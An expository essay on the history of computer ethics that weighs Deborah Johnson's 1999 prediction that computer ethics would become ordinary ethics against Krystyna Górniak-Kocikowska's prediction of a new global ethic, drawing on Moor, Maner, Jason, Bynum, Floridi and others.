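# The "Johnson hypothesis" that computer ethics would become ordinary ethics

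## Computer ethics in the 1990s and the dispute over new moral problems

The Johnson hypothesis is the philosopher Deborah G. Johnson's 1999 prediction about computer ethics, the study of moral questions that computers raise. She expected people to stop treating these questions as a separate subject and to deal with them as part of ordinary ethics, the moral thinking they do about everyday life. Four years earlier, the philosopher Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska had predicted instead that computer ethics would grow into an ethic for the whole world. The field was then young and rather small, and its members disagreed on the basic question of whether computers had created new kinds of moral problems or had only given old problems a new form.

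### Applied ethics and its newest branch

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Immanuel Kant held that an act is right only if the person doing it could will that everyone act on the same principle. Jeremy Bentham, whose theory is called utilitarianism, held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Both meant their theories to apply to every human act. Applied ethics deals with the moral questions of a particular area, such as medicine or business, and the people who work in it usually take their theory from Kant, Bentham or another general source.

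Applied ethics grew quickly in the 1980s, with new journals and conferences on topics from animal rights to the philosophy of sport, but its standing among philosophers stayed low. Müller writes in *The History of Digital Ethics* that traditional philosophers treat such practical fields as a "poor and slightly embarrassing cousin who has to work for a living".

Computer ethics got its name in 1976. Walter Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University and noticed that his cases often became more complicated or changed in character once computers were involved. Some of the problems seemed wholly new to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Maner decided that such cases needed a separate branch of applied ethics, considered calling it "information ethics", and settled on "computer ethics". He defined it as the study of ethical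 problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". The three verbs differ in strength. A computer aggravates a problem if it makes an old wrong easier or more common, transforms it if it changes the terms of the question, and creates it only if nobody could have faced it before.

Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, credits the founding of the field to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who was already writing about the social dangers of computing machines in 1948. It is unclear who first used the phrase "computer ethics". Maner says he coined it in 1976, but Müller thinks the first use was probably Johnson's, in an article for the magazine *Professional Engineer*. Both accounts may be right, since Maner could have used the phrase in the classroom before anyone printed it, and he and Johnson were colleagues in the same philosophy department.

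### Moor's policy vacuums

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the most influential explanation of why computers raise so many moral questions. His essay won a competition held by the journal *Metaphilosophy* and was the lead article in its October 1985 special issue on computers and ethics.

*What Is Computer Ethics?* (Moor, 1985) begins with a property Moor calls logical malleability. People can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. Because a computer, unlike a can opener, has no fixed job, Moor expected people to use computers nearly everywhere. Computers give people new capabilities, and so new choices about whether to use them. Often no rule covers the new situation, or the existing rules seem inadequate. Moor calls this a policy vacuum, using "policy" broadly to include personal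 rules of conduct as well as laws.

Moor thinks it is usually impossible to fill a policy vacuum just by applying an ethical theory, because there is often a conceptual muddle behind it. His example is the protection of computer programs. To decide who owns a program, we first have to decide what a program is. If it is an idea or an algorithm, nobody owns it. If it is the expression of an idea, copyright traditionally covers it, and if it is a process, patents do. The choice even affects what the facts are, since it determines when two programs count as the same program. Once these concepts are clear, we still have to ask why intellectual property deserves protection at all.

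Moor excludes from computer ethics wrongs that involve computers only incidentally. If a burglar steals office computers along with other equipment, for example, the law and ordinary morality already cover the case.

He also expected the muddles to spread. He distinguished two stages, modeled on the Industrial Revolution: an introduction stage, in which people use computers for standard jobs and ask how well the computers do them, and a permeation stage, in which computers become part of the activity and people start to ask what the activity is. His example was the 1984 presidential election, when the American television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The question had been how efficiently computers count votes, but it became what a fair election is if some people know the result before they vote.

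A policy vacuum can be temporary, though. Early users of mainframe computers had no rules about reading one another's files, and it was unclear whether anyone could own software. Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, points out that laws and conventions have since filled both gaps, while new inventions keep creating others. If the field's purpose is to fill policy vacuums, how long it lasts depends on whether new ones keep appearing.

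Moor's essay did not settle whether the problems were new in kind. He called computer ethics a discipline in its own right and wrote that "Applied ethics is not simply ethics applied," but he also wrote that general ethical theory is essential for comparing and justifying policies. Maner, Johnson and Górniak-Kocikowska all built on his work and reached quite different conclusions.

### The uniqueness debate

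The dispute began as a conversation at Old Dominion in the late 1970s. Johnson was interested in Maner's proposed field but did not believe his claim that computers generate wholly new ethical problems. She granted that they gave old problems a "new twist". Other scholars joined in after Maner made his case in a 1995 conference lecture, and the exchange became known as the uniqueness debate.

Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, the published version of the lecture, distinguishes two views. The weaker view is that computers transform some moral issues so much that the altered issues deserve separate study. The stronger view is that computers create entirely new issues that come up nowhere else. Maner thought the weaker view was enough to justify the field, but he spent most of the paper on the stronger one. By then he had given up the part of his original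 definition that gave special status to problems computers merely aggravate.

Maner's test for uniqueness is the lack of a satisfactory analogy, which must involve a machine other than a computer and prompt moral intuitions that carry over readily to the computer case. His simplest example is a hospital system in Washington, D.C., that stored the date in a 16-bit word as the number of days since January 1, 1900. The word could hold nothing larger than 32,767, so when the count reached 32,768 on September 19, 1989, the whole system collapsed and the staff had to work by hand for a lengthy period. A car's odometer also runs out of digits and returns to zero, but Maner rejects the comparison because the car's engine and brakes keep working. He finds no machine without a computer in it that fails in the same catastrophic way.

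He concludes from examples like this that people cannot always resolve an unfamiliar moral problem by transferring their judgment from a similar, familiar one, as they normally do. When no old case is close enough, the lack of an analogy "forces us to discover new moral values, formulate new moral principles", and develop new policies and new ways of thinking about the issues.

This last step is doubtful. The hospital's failure was of an unusual kind, but it is hard to see which new value anyone needs to judge it. A general duty not to endanger patients through carelessness seems to cover the case, even if engineers have to learn new ways of being careful.

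Another of Maner's examples, the copying of software, is more promising, because the moral question itself seems to change. Someone who copies a program gets a perfect duplicate, and the owner still has the original. Maner concludes that an administrator at Brown University was mistaken to call software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". He rejects the photocopier as an analogy because photocopies are imperfect and get worse with each generation. But the owner of a photocopied page also keeps the page, so the feature on which Maner's moral point depends, that the owner loses nothing, existed before computers. Computers improved the quality of the copy, which looks more like support for his weaker view.

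Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, make a similar complaint about Maner's whole list. They write that none of his cases is uncontroversially unique, and that they would be surprised if any important moral issue belonged to only one area. They add that unique topics do not make a discipline unique, and that a field can be a discipline without them. Environmental ethics, for example, shares the value of life with other fields but may differ from them in its methods or aims. If this is right, whether computers create new moral problems has less bearing on whether computer ethics should be a separate field than Maner supposed.

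Maner himself admitted in 1996 that after fifteen years nobody had assembled "a critical mass of self-defining core issues" for computer ethics, though he hoped there would one day be enough new and transformed issues to define the field. *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, his 1999 revision of the paper, repeated the admission but changed the fifteen years to twenty.

Johnson replied that computers produce new species of familiar moral issues, such as privacy and property, and that these do not require new ethical theories.

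Gary James Jason, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, had gone much further than Johnson. *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (Jason, 1990) defended "the curmudgeonly thesis that there is no such subject". Jason distinguished what concerns philosophers directly from what merely prompts them to think. A cheeseburger may lead someone to the problem of induction by making him wonder how he knows that the bread is nutritious rather than poisonous, but a hot dog could do the same. He held that anything replaceable in this way concerns philosophers only indirectly, and argued that computers are replaceable in all the standard examples. Hidden microphones and fingerprint files also threaten privacy. Liability is hard to assign when a programming error gives a cancer patient an overdose of radiation, but it is just as hard to assign when a car with badly designed emergency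 brakes rolls over a bystander, and nobody proposes a field of automobile ethics. Copying software raises the same question as copying a film on videotape. Jason regarded these questions as important for lawyers but of no interest to moral theorists.

Jason's test would also exclude other applied fields, since he says that they too fail to build broad theories. A reader who thinks medical ethics is a real subject therefore has a reason to doubt the test. Jason also infers rather quickly that nothing philosophical is at stake in who owns a program because lawyers must settle the matter. Moor's question of why intellectual property deserves protection is a moral one, whoever answers it. The comparison with other machines is harder to dismiss. Maner closed his own paper with a version of it from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, who noted that the printing press, the locomotive and the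 telephone all changed society, yet none has its own branch of ethics.

### ETHICOMP and the two predictions

Maner gave his 1995 lecture at the first ETHICOMP, an international conference on the ethical and social side of computing, held at De Montfort University in Leicester, England, from March 28 to 30. Times Higher Education's *Companies offered ethics advice* (1995) reported that people from 14 countries attended and provisionally backed a worldwide network of centres on socially responsible computing. Further meetings followed about every 18 months, and ETHICOMP's *The Conference* counts around 800 papers across the first eleven. The programme of the first meeting, which Southern Connecticut State University has kept online, lists Maner as a keynote speaker and includes an accepted paper by Górniak-Kocikowska.

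Górniak-Kocikowska was born in Poland in 1947. According to the entry *Krystyna Gorniak-Kocikowska* (1996) in Who's Who in Polish America, she earned her doctorate in philosophy at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, moved to the United States in 1989, and began teaching at Southern Connecticut State University in 1992. Johnson, who predicted that computer ethics would become ordinary ethics, had done as much as anyone to establish the field. She had moved from Old Dominion to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute by the early 1980s, and in 1985 she published *Computer Ethics*, the first major textbook in the field, which largely set its research agenda for the next decade. An author note in a later book by Johnson and Miller describes her as a professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia.

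Terrell Ward Bynum, who named the two predictions, had ties to several sides of the dispute. He edited *Metaphilosophy* when it published Moor's essay, and he founded ETHICOMP with Simon Rogerson of De Montfort. He entered the field through Maner's 1978 workshop and directed a research center on computing and society at Southern Connecticut, where Górniak-Kocikowska was a colleague. His sympathies may have affected how he drew the contrast. He groups Wiener, Maner and Górniak-Kocikowska as thinkers who see computers as ethically revolutionary, and contrasts them with Johnson, whom he calls "more conservative."

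Górniak-Kocikowska (1996), in *The Computer Revolution and the Problems of Global Ethics*, predicts that computer ethics will lead to a new ethical theory with a global reach, much as she thinks Kant's and Bentham's theories were responses to the printing press. Johnson, in her keynote address at the ETHICOMP meeting in Rome in October 1999, predicts that "computer ethics as such disappears" and becomes ordinary ethics. Bynum named these predictions the Górniak hypothesis and the Johnson hypothesis in the summer of 2000, in an American Philosophical Association newsletter on computing.

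## Johnson's case that computer ethics would become ordinary ethics

Johnson called her Rome keynote "Computer Ethics in the 21st Century", and Richard Spinello and Herman Tavani published it in their 2001 anthology *Readings in CyberEthics*. ETHICOMP's conference page lists four directors for the meeting, including Bynum and Antonio Marturano of LUISS Guido Carli University in Rome. Marturano later published objections to the keynote.

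The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computer Ethics* quotes two sentences from the keynote. In them Johnson predicts that computer ethics will become ordinary ethics and that people will also be able to say that "ordinary ethics has become computer ethics", but she gives no reasons. To reconstruct her argument, one has to turn to what she wrote around the same time: her essay on the uniqueness debate, a fuller version of it in the third edition of her textbook, and an encyclopedia entry from a few years later.

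Johnson's argument is roughly that computers change how people carry out actions, which produces new forms of familiar moral problems. These problems take some work to understand but do not call for a new ethical theory. Once people are used to computers, they have no reason to set these problems apart from others. Johnson defends most of this at length, but she says very little about why familiarity should bring the field to an end.

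### Instrumentation and new species

Johnson holds that computers change the "instrumentation" of human action, meaning the physical events involved in acting. Someone who writes on a computer changes the state of some microchips instead of moving a pencil over paper. This difference does not matter morally. But someone alone in a room can now release a virus with a few keystrokes and disrupt thousands of people's lives. A customer who buys something from a computerized business also leaves a lasting record, which the business can combine with others to make a profile. Words in an e-mail last until someone deletes them, whereas spoken words last only as long as listeners remember them.

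Some of this was possible before computers. Johnson points out that an employer could always have set up cameras to record every movement of the staff, but doing so would have been difficult and expensive. Computers made such records cheap and nearly effortless.

Johnson thinks philosophers have paid little attention to instrumentation because they concentrate on ethical theory and assume that it will cover whatever people do. But any moral analysis presupposes that people have certain kinds of bodies and live in a certain kind of physical world. Moral problems arise when technology changes that world and the old norms no longer quite fit it. Johnson places computers in a long series of such changes, along with electricity, guns, airplanes and organ transplants. She does not say what became of the earlier ones, but the comparison suits her prediction, since the ethics of electricity is not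 a separate subject today.

Johnson calls the resulting problems "new species of traditional moral issues". Each belongs to an old genus, such as privacy, property or harm, but has features that nobody has dealt with before. In *Computer Ethics*, Johnson (2001) uses this distinction against Maner, who had argued that computers create a unique obligation to people with disabilities. Maner thought that because a computer can adapt to almost any need, we have a duty to make it accessible to everyone, and that this duty could not have existed before. Johnson replies that he confuses a unique machine with a unique moral situation, because his argument relies on the old duty to help people in need, and the same argument would support universal access to vaccines or food.

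Johnson also argues, more generally, that we could not recognize a problem about computers as a moral problem unless it connected with moral ideas we already have. As an analogy, she imagines creatures from outer space who look and talk somewhat like us but occasionally behave strangely. We would have no basis, she argues, for calling the strange behavior immoral unless it resembled something we already condemn, such as killing or lying.

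This argument proves less than it seems to, because people may need a familiar concept to notice a moral problem and still find that the concept does not help them solve it. The argument also makes the thesis hard to test. Almost any problem fits a genus as wide as "harm", and Johnson would not count a problem that fitted no genus as a moral problem.

### The ownership of software

Johnson's main example of a new species is the ownership of computer programs. Before computers, she writes, it was inconceivable that a sequence of steps expressed in ones and zeros could have any value. When programs became valuable, people wanted to own them, as they want to own other valuable things. Property disputes are an ancient genus, but no earlier kind of property had the same combination of features as a program, the most important of which is that it is easy to copy.

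Lawyers therefore had to decide what a program is, as Moor had pointed out. Johnson adds to Moor's list the possibility that a program is a series of mental steps, which a person could in principle carry out in the head. Johnson and Miller explain in *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, in the fourth edition of the textbook, that patent law does not let anyone own mental steps because the owner could then legally forbid other people to go through them. Misclassifying programs might therefore have restricted freedom of thought.

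Johnson writes that policy makers "in a sense, made computer software what it is" by deciding how the law should treat it. They decided that copyright applied to programs, and later that patents applied to some of them. Each decision partly defined what software was, so she does not think there was already a correct answer for the courts to find.

The example supports her view that old norms remain relevant, since the whole dispute took place in terms of property law. It also shows that applying those norms can take a lot of work. Johnson therefore criticizes what she calls the traditionalist account, on which people only have to extend existing norms to computers. She accepts this as a starting point, because it describes what people often do and lets them use what they have already learned about property or confidential conversation. But it makes the process look mechanical. How private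 an e-mail should be depends on whether we think of it as a letter, a postcard or a phone call. A cookie, the small file by which a website keeps track of a visitor, could be like a shop asking for a zip code or like a camera in the visitor's home. People often make the moral decision unknowingly when they choose the comparison.

Her other criticism is that old norms may not be worth extending. Anyone who always extends them is presuming that we "currently have an ideal moral world". In the early days of computing, many programmers noticed that they could give a program away without losing it, and hoped for a new system of distribution that would make software available to everyone. A court that simply treated programs like earlier kinds of property would never have considered such a system.

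Johnson also concedes that new species do not always fit the old categories, and that some challenge them or straddle several. Privacy is probably a good example, though not the one she gives, because computers led philosophers to revise the concept. According to Bynum's 2001 *Computer Ethics* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several scholars since the mid-1960s had defined privacy as control over personal information. Moor and Tavani argued that restricted access was a better definition, and Helen Nissenbaum argued that people can have a claim to privacy even in public places.

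This concession does not necessarily undermine her view that no new ethical theory is needed, because a moral concept such as privacy is different from an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. A follower of Bentham can adopt any of these definitions and still judge a policy on privacy by the happiness and suffering it causes. But Johnson gives no test for when changes to moral concepts would amount to a change of theory.

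### From familiar technology to ordinary ethics

One could hold this view about moral problems without expecting computer ethics to disappear. The prediction also needs a premise about familiarity, and Bynum supplies one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He writes that as information technology becomes part of everyday surroundings, people may stop noticing it, and will then have no use for a separate term for the moral questions it raises.

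Johnson's own version is shorter and more cautious. It comes at the end of an encyclopedia entry, also called *Computer Ethics*, which she wrote in the early 2000s. She writes that as people get more used to acting with and through computers, "the difference between ethics and computer ethics may well disappear". In the sentence before, she says that new ethical issues will certainly arise, so she expected people to keep facing such issues but to stop treating them as a separate category.

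The idea of instrumentation helps explain the other half of the prediction, that ordinary ethics becomes computer ethics. If moral thinking always presupposes some physical world, then in a world full of computers it will come to presuppose computers. Ordinary activities such as buying, talking and driving may now create a record. Someone who wants to keep a friend's secret has to know what happens to a message after it is sent. On this reading, Johnson was predicting that everyday morality would take over the subject matter of computer ethics and change in the process.

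The weakest part of the argument is the step from computers becoming familiar to computer ethics disappearing. Medicine has long been familiar, but medical ethics is still a separate field, partly because doctors make decisions that other people do not. Computing has specialists too. In the encyclopedia entry, Johnson says that an information society depends on their expertise and describes the codes of conduct written by their professional associations. These specialists might need an ethics of their own even if everyone else had stopped noticing computers.

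Moor also expected computers to spread everywhere, but he drew a different conclusion. In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, his keynote at the 1996 ETHICOMP in Madrid, three years before Johnson's keynote, he said that as computing becomes more prevalent, computer ethics "becomes more difficult and more important". The two views are compatible if the work can grow while the people doing it stop calling it computer ethics, but they conflict if the work needs specialists.

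### Bynum's two readings

Bynum first interpreted the prediction in the summer of 2000. He concluded that Johnson's hypothesis was "essentially the opposite" of Górniak-Kocikowska's. As he read her, Johnson expected theories like Kant's and Bentham's to remain the foundation of moral thinking rather than give way to a new global ethic. He noted that the two predictions seem the same at first sight, since both women expected computer ethics to end as a separate branch and in some sense to become everyone's ethics.

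By August 2001 Bynum had changed his mind. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he quoted the same two sentences from the keynote but described Johnson's hypothesis as a claim about whether people would keep using the name "computer ethics". He now called it a different kind of claim from Górniak-Kocikowska's, "though not inconsistent with it". He wrote that the two hypotheses together describe a future in which the subject is globally important and part of everyday life but may have lost its name. A month later, in the abstract of his journal article *Computer ethics* (Bynum, 2001), he referred to Górniak-Kocikowska's "hypothesis" and Johnson's "speculation".

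The two readings differ because the prediction can mean at least three things:

- The name claim: people will stop using the term "computer ethics".
- The field claim: computer ethics will end as a separate field, with its own courses, journals and specialists.
- The theory claim: inherited ethical theories such as Kant's and Bentham's will remain sufficient.

None of these claims implies the others. If scholars renamed the field and carried on as before, only the name claim would be true. Medical ethics has flourished for decades while taking its theories from Kant and Bentham, so the theory claim gives little support to the field claim. If Górniak-Kocikowska was right, the separate field will end because a new theory has grown out of it, which would make the field claim true and the theory claim false.

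In 2000 Bynum attributed the theory claim and the field claim to Johnson, but in 2001 he attributed mainly the name claim to her. His later reading fits the wording of the keynote, which does not mention Kant or Bentham. But it leaves out Johnson's view, clear in both her essay and her 2001 textbook, that computers do not call for a new ethical theory. She and Górniak-Kocikowska do disagree on that point, and Bynum's first reading was better. Their two predictions are consistent only if Johnson's is read as being about the name.

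At the start of her essay, Johnson suggests that if the issues of computer ethics are not unique, "perhaps" philosophers would do better to treat them within philosophical ethics and in standard ethics courses. This inference may be too quick because, as Floridi and Sanders observed, a field can be a discipline without having unique problems. The question was contested enough for Himma (2003) to devote an article to it, *The relationship between the uniqueness of computer ethics and its independence*.

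### Marturano's objection

Marturano (2002), in *The role of metaethics and the future of computer ethics*, took Johnson to be making the field claim, and distinguished two ways it might come true. Philosophers might stop regarding computer ethics as part of applied ethics. Marturano thought this would end applied ethics as a whole, presumably because any reason for rejecting one branch would count against the others. Or they might only stop regarding it as an autonomous discipline, in which case only the separate subject would disappear.

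Marturano argued that every scientific field now has some computing of its own, so bioethics and engineering ethics will have to deal with questions about computers for the foreseeable future. It may therefore one day make no sense to speak of computer ethics as a separate field. But he concluded that computer ethics would not simply become ordinary ethics, because its questions would go to specialists in other branches of applied ethics.

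How far Marturano's objection contradicts Johnson depends on what she meant by "ordinary". If ordinary ethics is any ethics without a special label for computers, a medical ethicist who thinks about patient databases is already doing it, and Marturano only adds detail to her prediction. If it is the moral thinking that everyone does in everyday life, he predicts something different. The phrase suggests the second meaning, as does her remark about people becoming accustomed to computers. On that reading his objection is good, because many questions about computers in hospitals or bridges require knowledge that most people lack.

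His own forecast was slow to come true in at least one field. O'Connell and Herkert (2004), in *Engineering Ethics and Computer Ethics*, observed that general textbooks on engineering ethics usually had a chapter on the environment but left computer ethics to books for computer engineers. Yet privacy, digital property and the reliability of computer systems matter to engineers of every kind. Ten years after his paper appeared, Marturano returned to it in *The future of computer ethics 12 years after* (2012), an editorial in memory of Alessandro D'Atri, who had directed the Rome conference with him. He judged that the paper's main ideas were still valid and in some ways more fruitful than those of later papers, though readers had not understood most of its ethical suggestions. His verdict carries limited weight because he was judging his own work.

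### Johnson's answer in 2009

The fourth edition of Johnson's textbook, written with contributions from the computer scientist Keith Miller, came out ten years after the keynote. In the opening chapter, Johnson asks "why computer ethics?" and why the issues are not "just ethical issues, period".

Johnson and Miller begin with Moor's answer, the policy vacuum, which they find correct but too broad, because policy vacuums also arise without computers. When employers began to test workers' urine for drugs, for example, it was unclear whether this was like watching them on the assembly line or like spying on them at home.

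Johnson and Miller also think that Moor's answer puts too much emphasis on newness. Many of their readers had never known a world without computers, and people already had habits, expectations and rules for using them. Johnson had expected computer ethics to disappear under more or less these conditions, but she and Miller draw a different conclusion in the book. They argue that because computers are now part of how society works, people need to examine their role at every stage from design to disposal, even where good policies are in place.

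One of Johnson and Miller's cases concerns a woman whose mother has Alzheimer's disease and lives in a nursing home. The home offers to put a radio tag the size of a grain of rice under the mother's skin so that staff can find her if she wanders off. The daughter worries that this would be demeaning. Johnson and Miller say she has to look beyond the chip itself and ask how the staff will use the data, and whether her mother will be freer to move about or will just see fewer people. The case closely fits the second half of the 1999 prediction, because how to treat one's mother is an ordinary moral question, and here nobody can answer it well without understanding a computer system.

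But in the book, Johnson and Miller do not repeat the first half. They argue that technologies affect human life in different ways, so a field that studies information technology in particular is worth having, and that "IT ethics is a subfield of ethics". The name has begun to change, since they say they will use "IT" in place of "computer" after the first chapter. They keep the theory claim, setting aside a recent proposal to extend ethical respect to all information objects and working with more established theories instead. They drop the field claim, at least for now, and describe the subfield as lively "at the moment".

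Johnson and Miller's reason for keeping computer ethics as a separate field is open to Jason's objection about automobile ethics, since cars also affect human life in their own way. Johnson and Miller remark that information technology seems, on the surface, to raise many more ethical issues than cars, electricity or bridges do. If that is the real reason for having a separate field, its future depends on how many new problems computers keep producing, however familiar the technology becomes.

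## Górniak-Kocikowska's case that computer ethics would become a global ethics

Górniak-Kocikowska also expected computers to keep producing new moral problems. Johnson believed people could handle them with inherited ethical theories, but Górniak-Kocikowska thought the problems would become so numerous and difficult that people would need a new ethic. She made this case in Leicester in 1995 and published it in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in April 1996.

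### From the printing press to a global ethic

Górniak-Kocikowska begins by arguing that the printing press is a better comparison for the computer revolution than the Industrial Revolution, which Moor had used. The press and the computer both help people think, exchange ideas, and connect across long distances, whereas the steam engine and the spinning machine replaced manual labor.

Once printed books were common in Europe, people could learn without a tutor or the owner of a manuscript collection controlling what they read. They stopped regarding knowledge as the secret of a few. Believers who used to obey the learned discovered that they could judge for themselves. According to Górniak-Kocikowska, this produced a new view of human beings as free and rational individuals, and Kant and Bentham built their theories on that view.

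People first tried to use the ethics of the Middle Ages and the Reformation to solve the problems that printing caused. They gradually realized that they needed new rules, and Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and others rethought human nature and society. Kant and Bentham developed their ethical theories only after that. Górniak-Kocikowska expects ethics to go through similar phases again, and she saw the first of them in the 1990s, when people were applying existing rules to computers, not always successfully, and calling for a return to "the old, good values".

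Górniak-Kocikowska expects the next ethic to reach further than Kant's or Bentham's. Both men meant their theories for all humanity, but she argues that the "human being" they had in mind was the educated European of the Enlightenment, and that their idea of rationality allowed Europeans to ignore anyone who reasoned differently. Religious ethics have spread only as far as their religions, none of which has covered the globe. But computer networks cross every border, and so do the moral problems they cause.

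She also has a more practical argument, about who must follow the rules. A code of conduct that applies only to doctors can work because doctors can regulate who practices medicine, but computer professionals cannot stop amateurs from doing much the same things. The rules of computer ethics will therefore be "ineffective unless respected by the vast majority" of computer users, who she thinks will eventually include most people on earth. A code for professionals alone might also differ from country to country, and even a common code might not prevent conflict, since programmers in two countries at war could both obey the rule that computers should strengthen national security.

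Górniak-Kocikowska concludes that the ethic of the future will be global in two senses. It will cover the whole earth, and it will cover "the totality of human actions and relations", since computers affect all of them.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she does not speculate about the concepts or principles of this ethic. Nor does she say when it will arrive, who will work it out, or how people with different moralities will come to accept it. She rules out only an ethic that comes from a single local culture, because computers would then help one group dominate the others.

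### The limits of the analogy

Górniak-Kocikowska dates Gutenberg's first printed book to 1450. Kant published his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* in 1785, and Bentham published his main work on ethics four years later. If the computer revolution took equally long, counting from the first electronic computers in the 1940s, the new ethic would appear around 2280. She thinks it will take "probably less time", but even a third as long would put it in the late 2050s. The lack of a new ethic today is therefore not evidence that she was wrong. But her prediction is hard to test because it has no deadline, and her comparison of dates is too loose to supply one. She puts about 140 years between Gutenberg's first book and the first press in North America, in 1639, but the dates she gives are 189 years apart.

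Another problem is that the press was only one cause of the changes Górniak-Kocikowska describes, as she admits in a note. In another note she remarks that printing did not transform life in China as it did in Europe, although the Chinese were printing books by around the year 600. She calls this an interesting subject but does not pursue it. The difference suggests that the effects of printing depended heavily on the society that adopted it. If the same is true of computers, they may affect ethics differently in different places.

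Even if printing did lead to the ethical theories of Kant and Bentham, the analogy seems to support a different prediction. The two theories contradict each other, and by Górniak-Kocikowska's own account neither became universal. They also grew out of a new conception of the person rather than a special ethics of printing. If history repeated itself, we should expect several rival theories from philosophers thinking about human nature in a world full of computers, and these philosophers might owe nothing to computer ethics.

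### Shared rules and shared theories

The argument about computer users also has a gap, because it treats a claim about what people need as a prediction. In the 1996 text, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Górniak-Kocikowska says that most of the earth's inhabitants "should" respect the rules of computer ethics, then restates this as computer ethics "will become universal". In a later version of the paper she changed the restatement to "should become universal", which removes the faulty step. She still predicted a global ethic elsewhere in the paper, but the need for common rules no longer supported the prediction.

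People often fail to get the rules they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Internet connects two hundred or more countries, and that the free-speech guarantee in the United States Constitution is only a "local law" on the Internet. Governments can continue to disagree about speech and block what they dislike. Majority support may not be enough either, because a few virus writers can do enormous damage however well everyone else behaves.

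Countries can agree on rules without sharing an ethical theory. Governments with very different moral traditions have long followed the same rules for international mail and air traffic. A follower of Kant and a follower of Bentham can both condemn the theft of passwords, for different reasons. So even a worldwide code for the use of computers would not show that a new theory had replaced the old ones.

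### Bynum's two signs of confirmation

Bynum has been the hypothesis's main supporter. In his encyclopedia entry, as revised in 2015, he writes that Górniak-Kocikowska "may well be right" because the Internet allows people, for the first time, to debate values in a setting not limited to one region, religion or culture. This is a good reason to expect a global debate, but not to expect agreement. Bynum adds that two theories, his own flourishing ethics and Luciano Floridi's information ethics, "appear to be confirming" her hypothesis.

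Floridi developed information ethics at Oxford, partly with the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. They observe that the standard theories focus on the person who acts or on the act itself. Environmental ethics focuses more on whatever the act affects, and holds that every living thing deserves some respect. Floridi extends this respect to everything that exists. He describes each thing as an information object, consisting of the data that make it what it is and the operations that determine how it reacts. Together these objects make up the "infosphere". Floridi uses "entropy" to mean damage to these objects, which differs from its meaning in physics. His four principles are that we ought not to cause entropy, ought to prevent it, ought to remove it, and ought to help information objects and the infosphere flourish.

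Suppose someone deletes the only copy of an archive that nobody would ever have read. Bentham would have no reason to object, because nobody suffers. On Floridi's theory the deletion is a minor wrong, though a good enough reason could outweigh it.

Floridi's theory partly matches Górniak-Kocikowska's prediction. It came out of computer ethics, and he means it to apply to every moral situation. He and Sanders also argue, against Johnson's view, that the standard theories are not an adequate foundation for computer ethics. But in 2000 Bynum took Górniak-Kocikowska to predict that a global ethic would supersede theories like Kant's and Bentham's, and Floridi's theory does not do that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he intends it to supplement the traditional theories and accepts that traditional considerations can sometimes override it.

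Information ethics is also global only in the sense that it is supposed to apply to everyone. Kant and Bentham intended the same for their theories, but Górniak-Kocikowska did not think that was enough. Floridi's theory would meet her standard only if people in many cultures accepted it, and Bynum gives no evidence that they do. Even within computer ethics, Johnson and Miller preferred to work with more established theories. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that information ethics is not immediately useful for solving particular problems, which makes it an unlikely source of rules for ordinary computer users.

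Bynum's own theory pays more attention to cultural differences. *Flourishing ethics* (2006) starts from Aristotle and adds ideas from modern science and some that resemble Taoism and Buddhism. One part of the theory deals only with human beings, and the other goes beyond them. Bynum takes from Wiener the idea that the purpose of a human life is to flourish by developing one's abilities, and that this requires freedom, equality, good will toward others, and as little compulsion from society as possible. People can flourish as nurses, musicians or diplomats, and under many customs and religions, so Bynum thinks many cultures could accept these principles.

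Capurro (2008), in *Intercultural Information Ethics*, welcomes this openness but points out that the emphasis on autonomy comes from Western social philosophy, much the same complaint that Górniak-Kocikowska made about Kant and Bentham. Bynum also expects flourishing ethics to deepen our understanding of the great ethical theories rather than replace them, so it has the same difficulty as Floridi's theory. Kantar and Bynum (2021), in *Global ethics for the digital age*, go further and say that flourishing ethics is "not a single ethical theory" but a family of similar ones, usable in many different cultures. That may well make it easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to count as the one ethic that Górniak-Kocikowska predicted.

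### Agreement without a new theory

In his 1996 keynote, Moor proposed a simpler way to reach shared norms. He argued that nearly all people value life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security, at least for themselves, because no person or culture could survive for long while ignoring them. Someone who takes the ethical point of view respects these core values in other people too.

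His example is a list of six things a website might do to a visitor's hard disk:

1. Plant a "time bomb" that destroys information.
2. Take information without the visitor's knowledge.
3. Leave a cookie without telling the visitor.
4. Leave a cookie and tell the visitor.
5. Leave nothing and take nothing.
6. Let the visitor accept or refuse cookies.

Moor thinks nobody could defend the first two on ethical grounds. People might disagree about whether the fifth or sixth is best, often because they disagree about facts, such as how well visitors would understand the choice. Evidence may settle some of these disputes, and imagining oneself in the other person's place may settle more. He accepts that some disagreement will remain.

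None of this needs a new ethical theory. But the values that Moor shows to be nearly universal are ones people hold for themselves, and he admits that even "the most evil villain" has them. Morality requires respecting these values in everyone, and he does not show that all cultures agree on that. He may also be too hopeful that agreement about facts will settle disputes. A government and its critics may agree on how Internet censorship affects security and freedom, but still disagree about which matters more.

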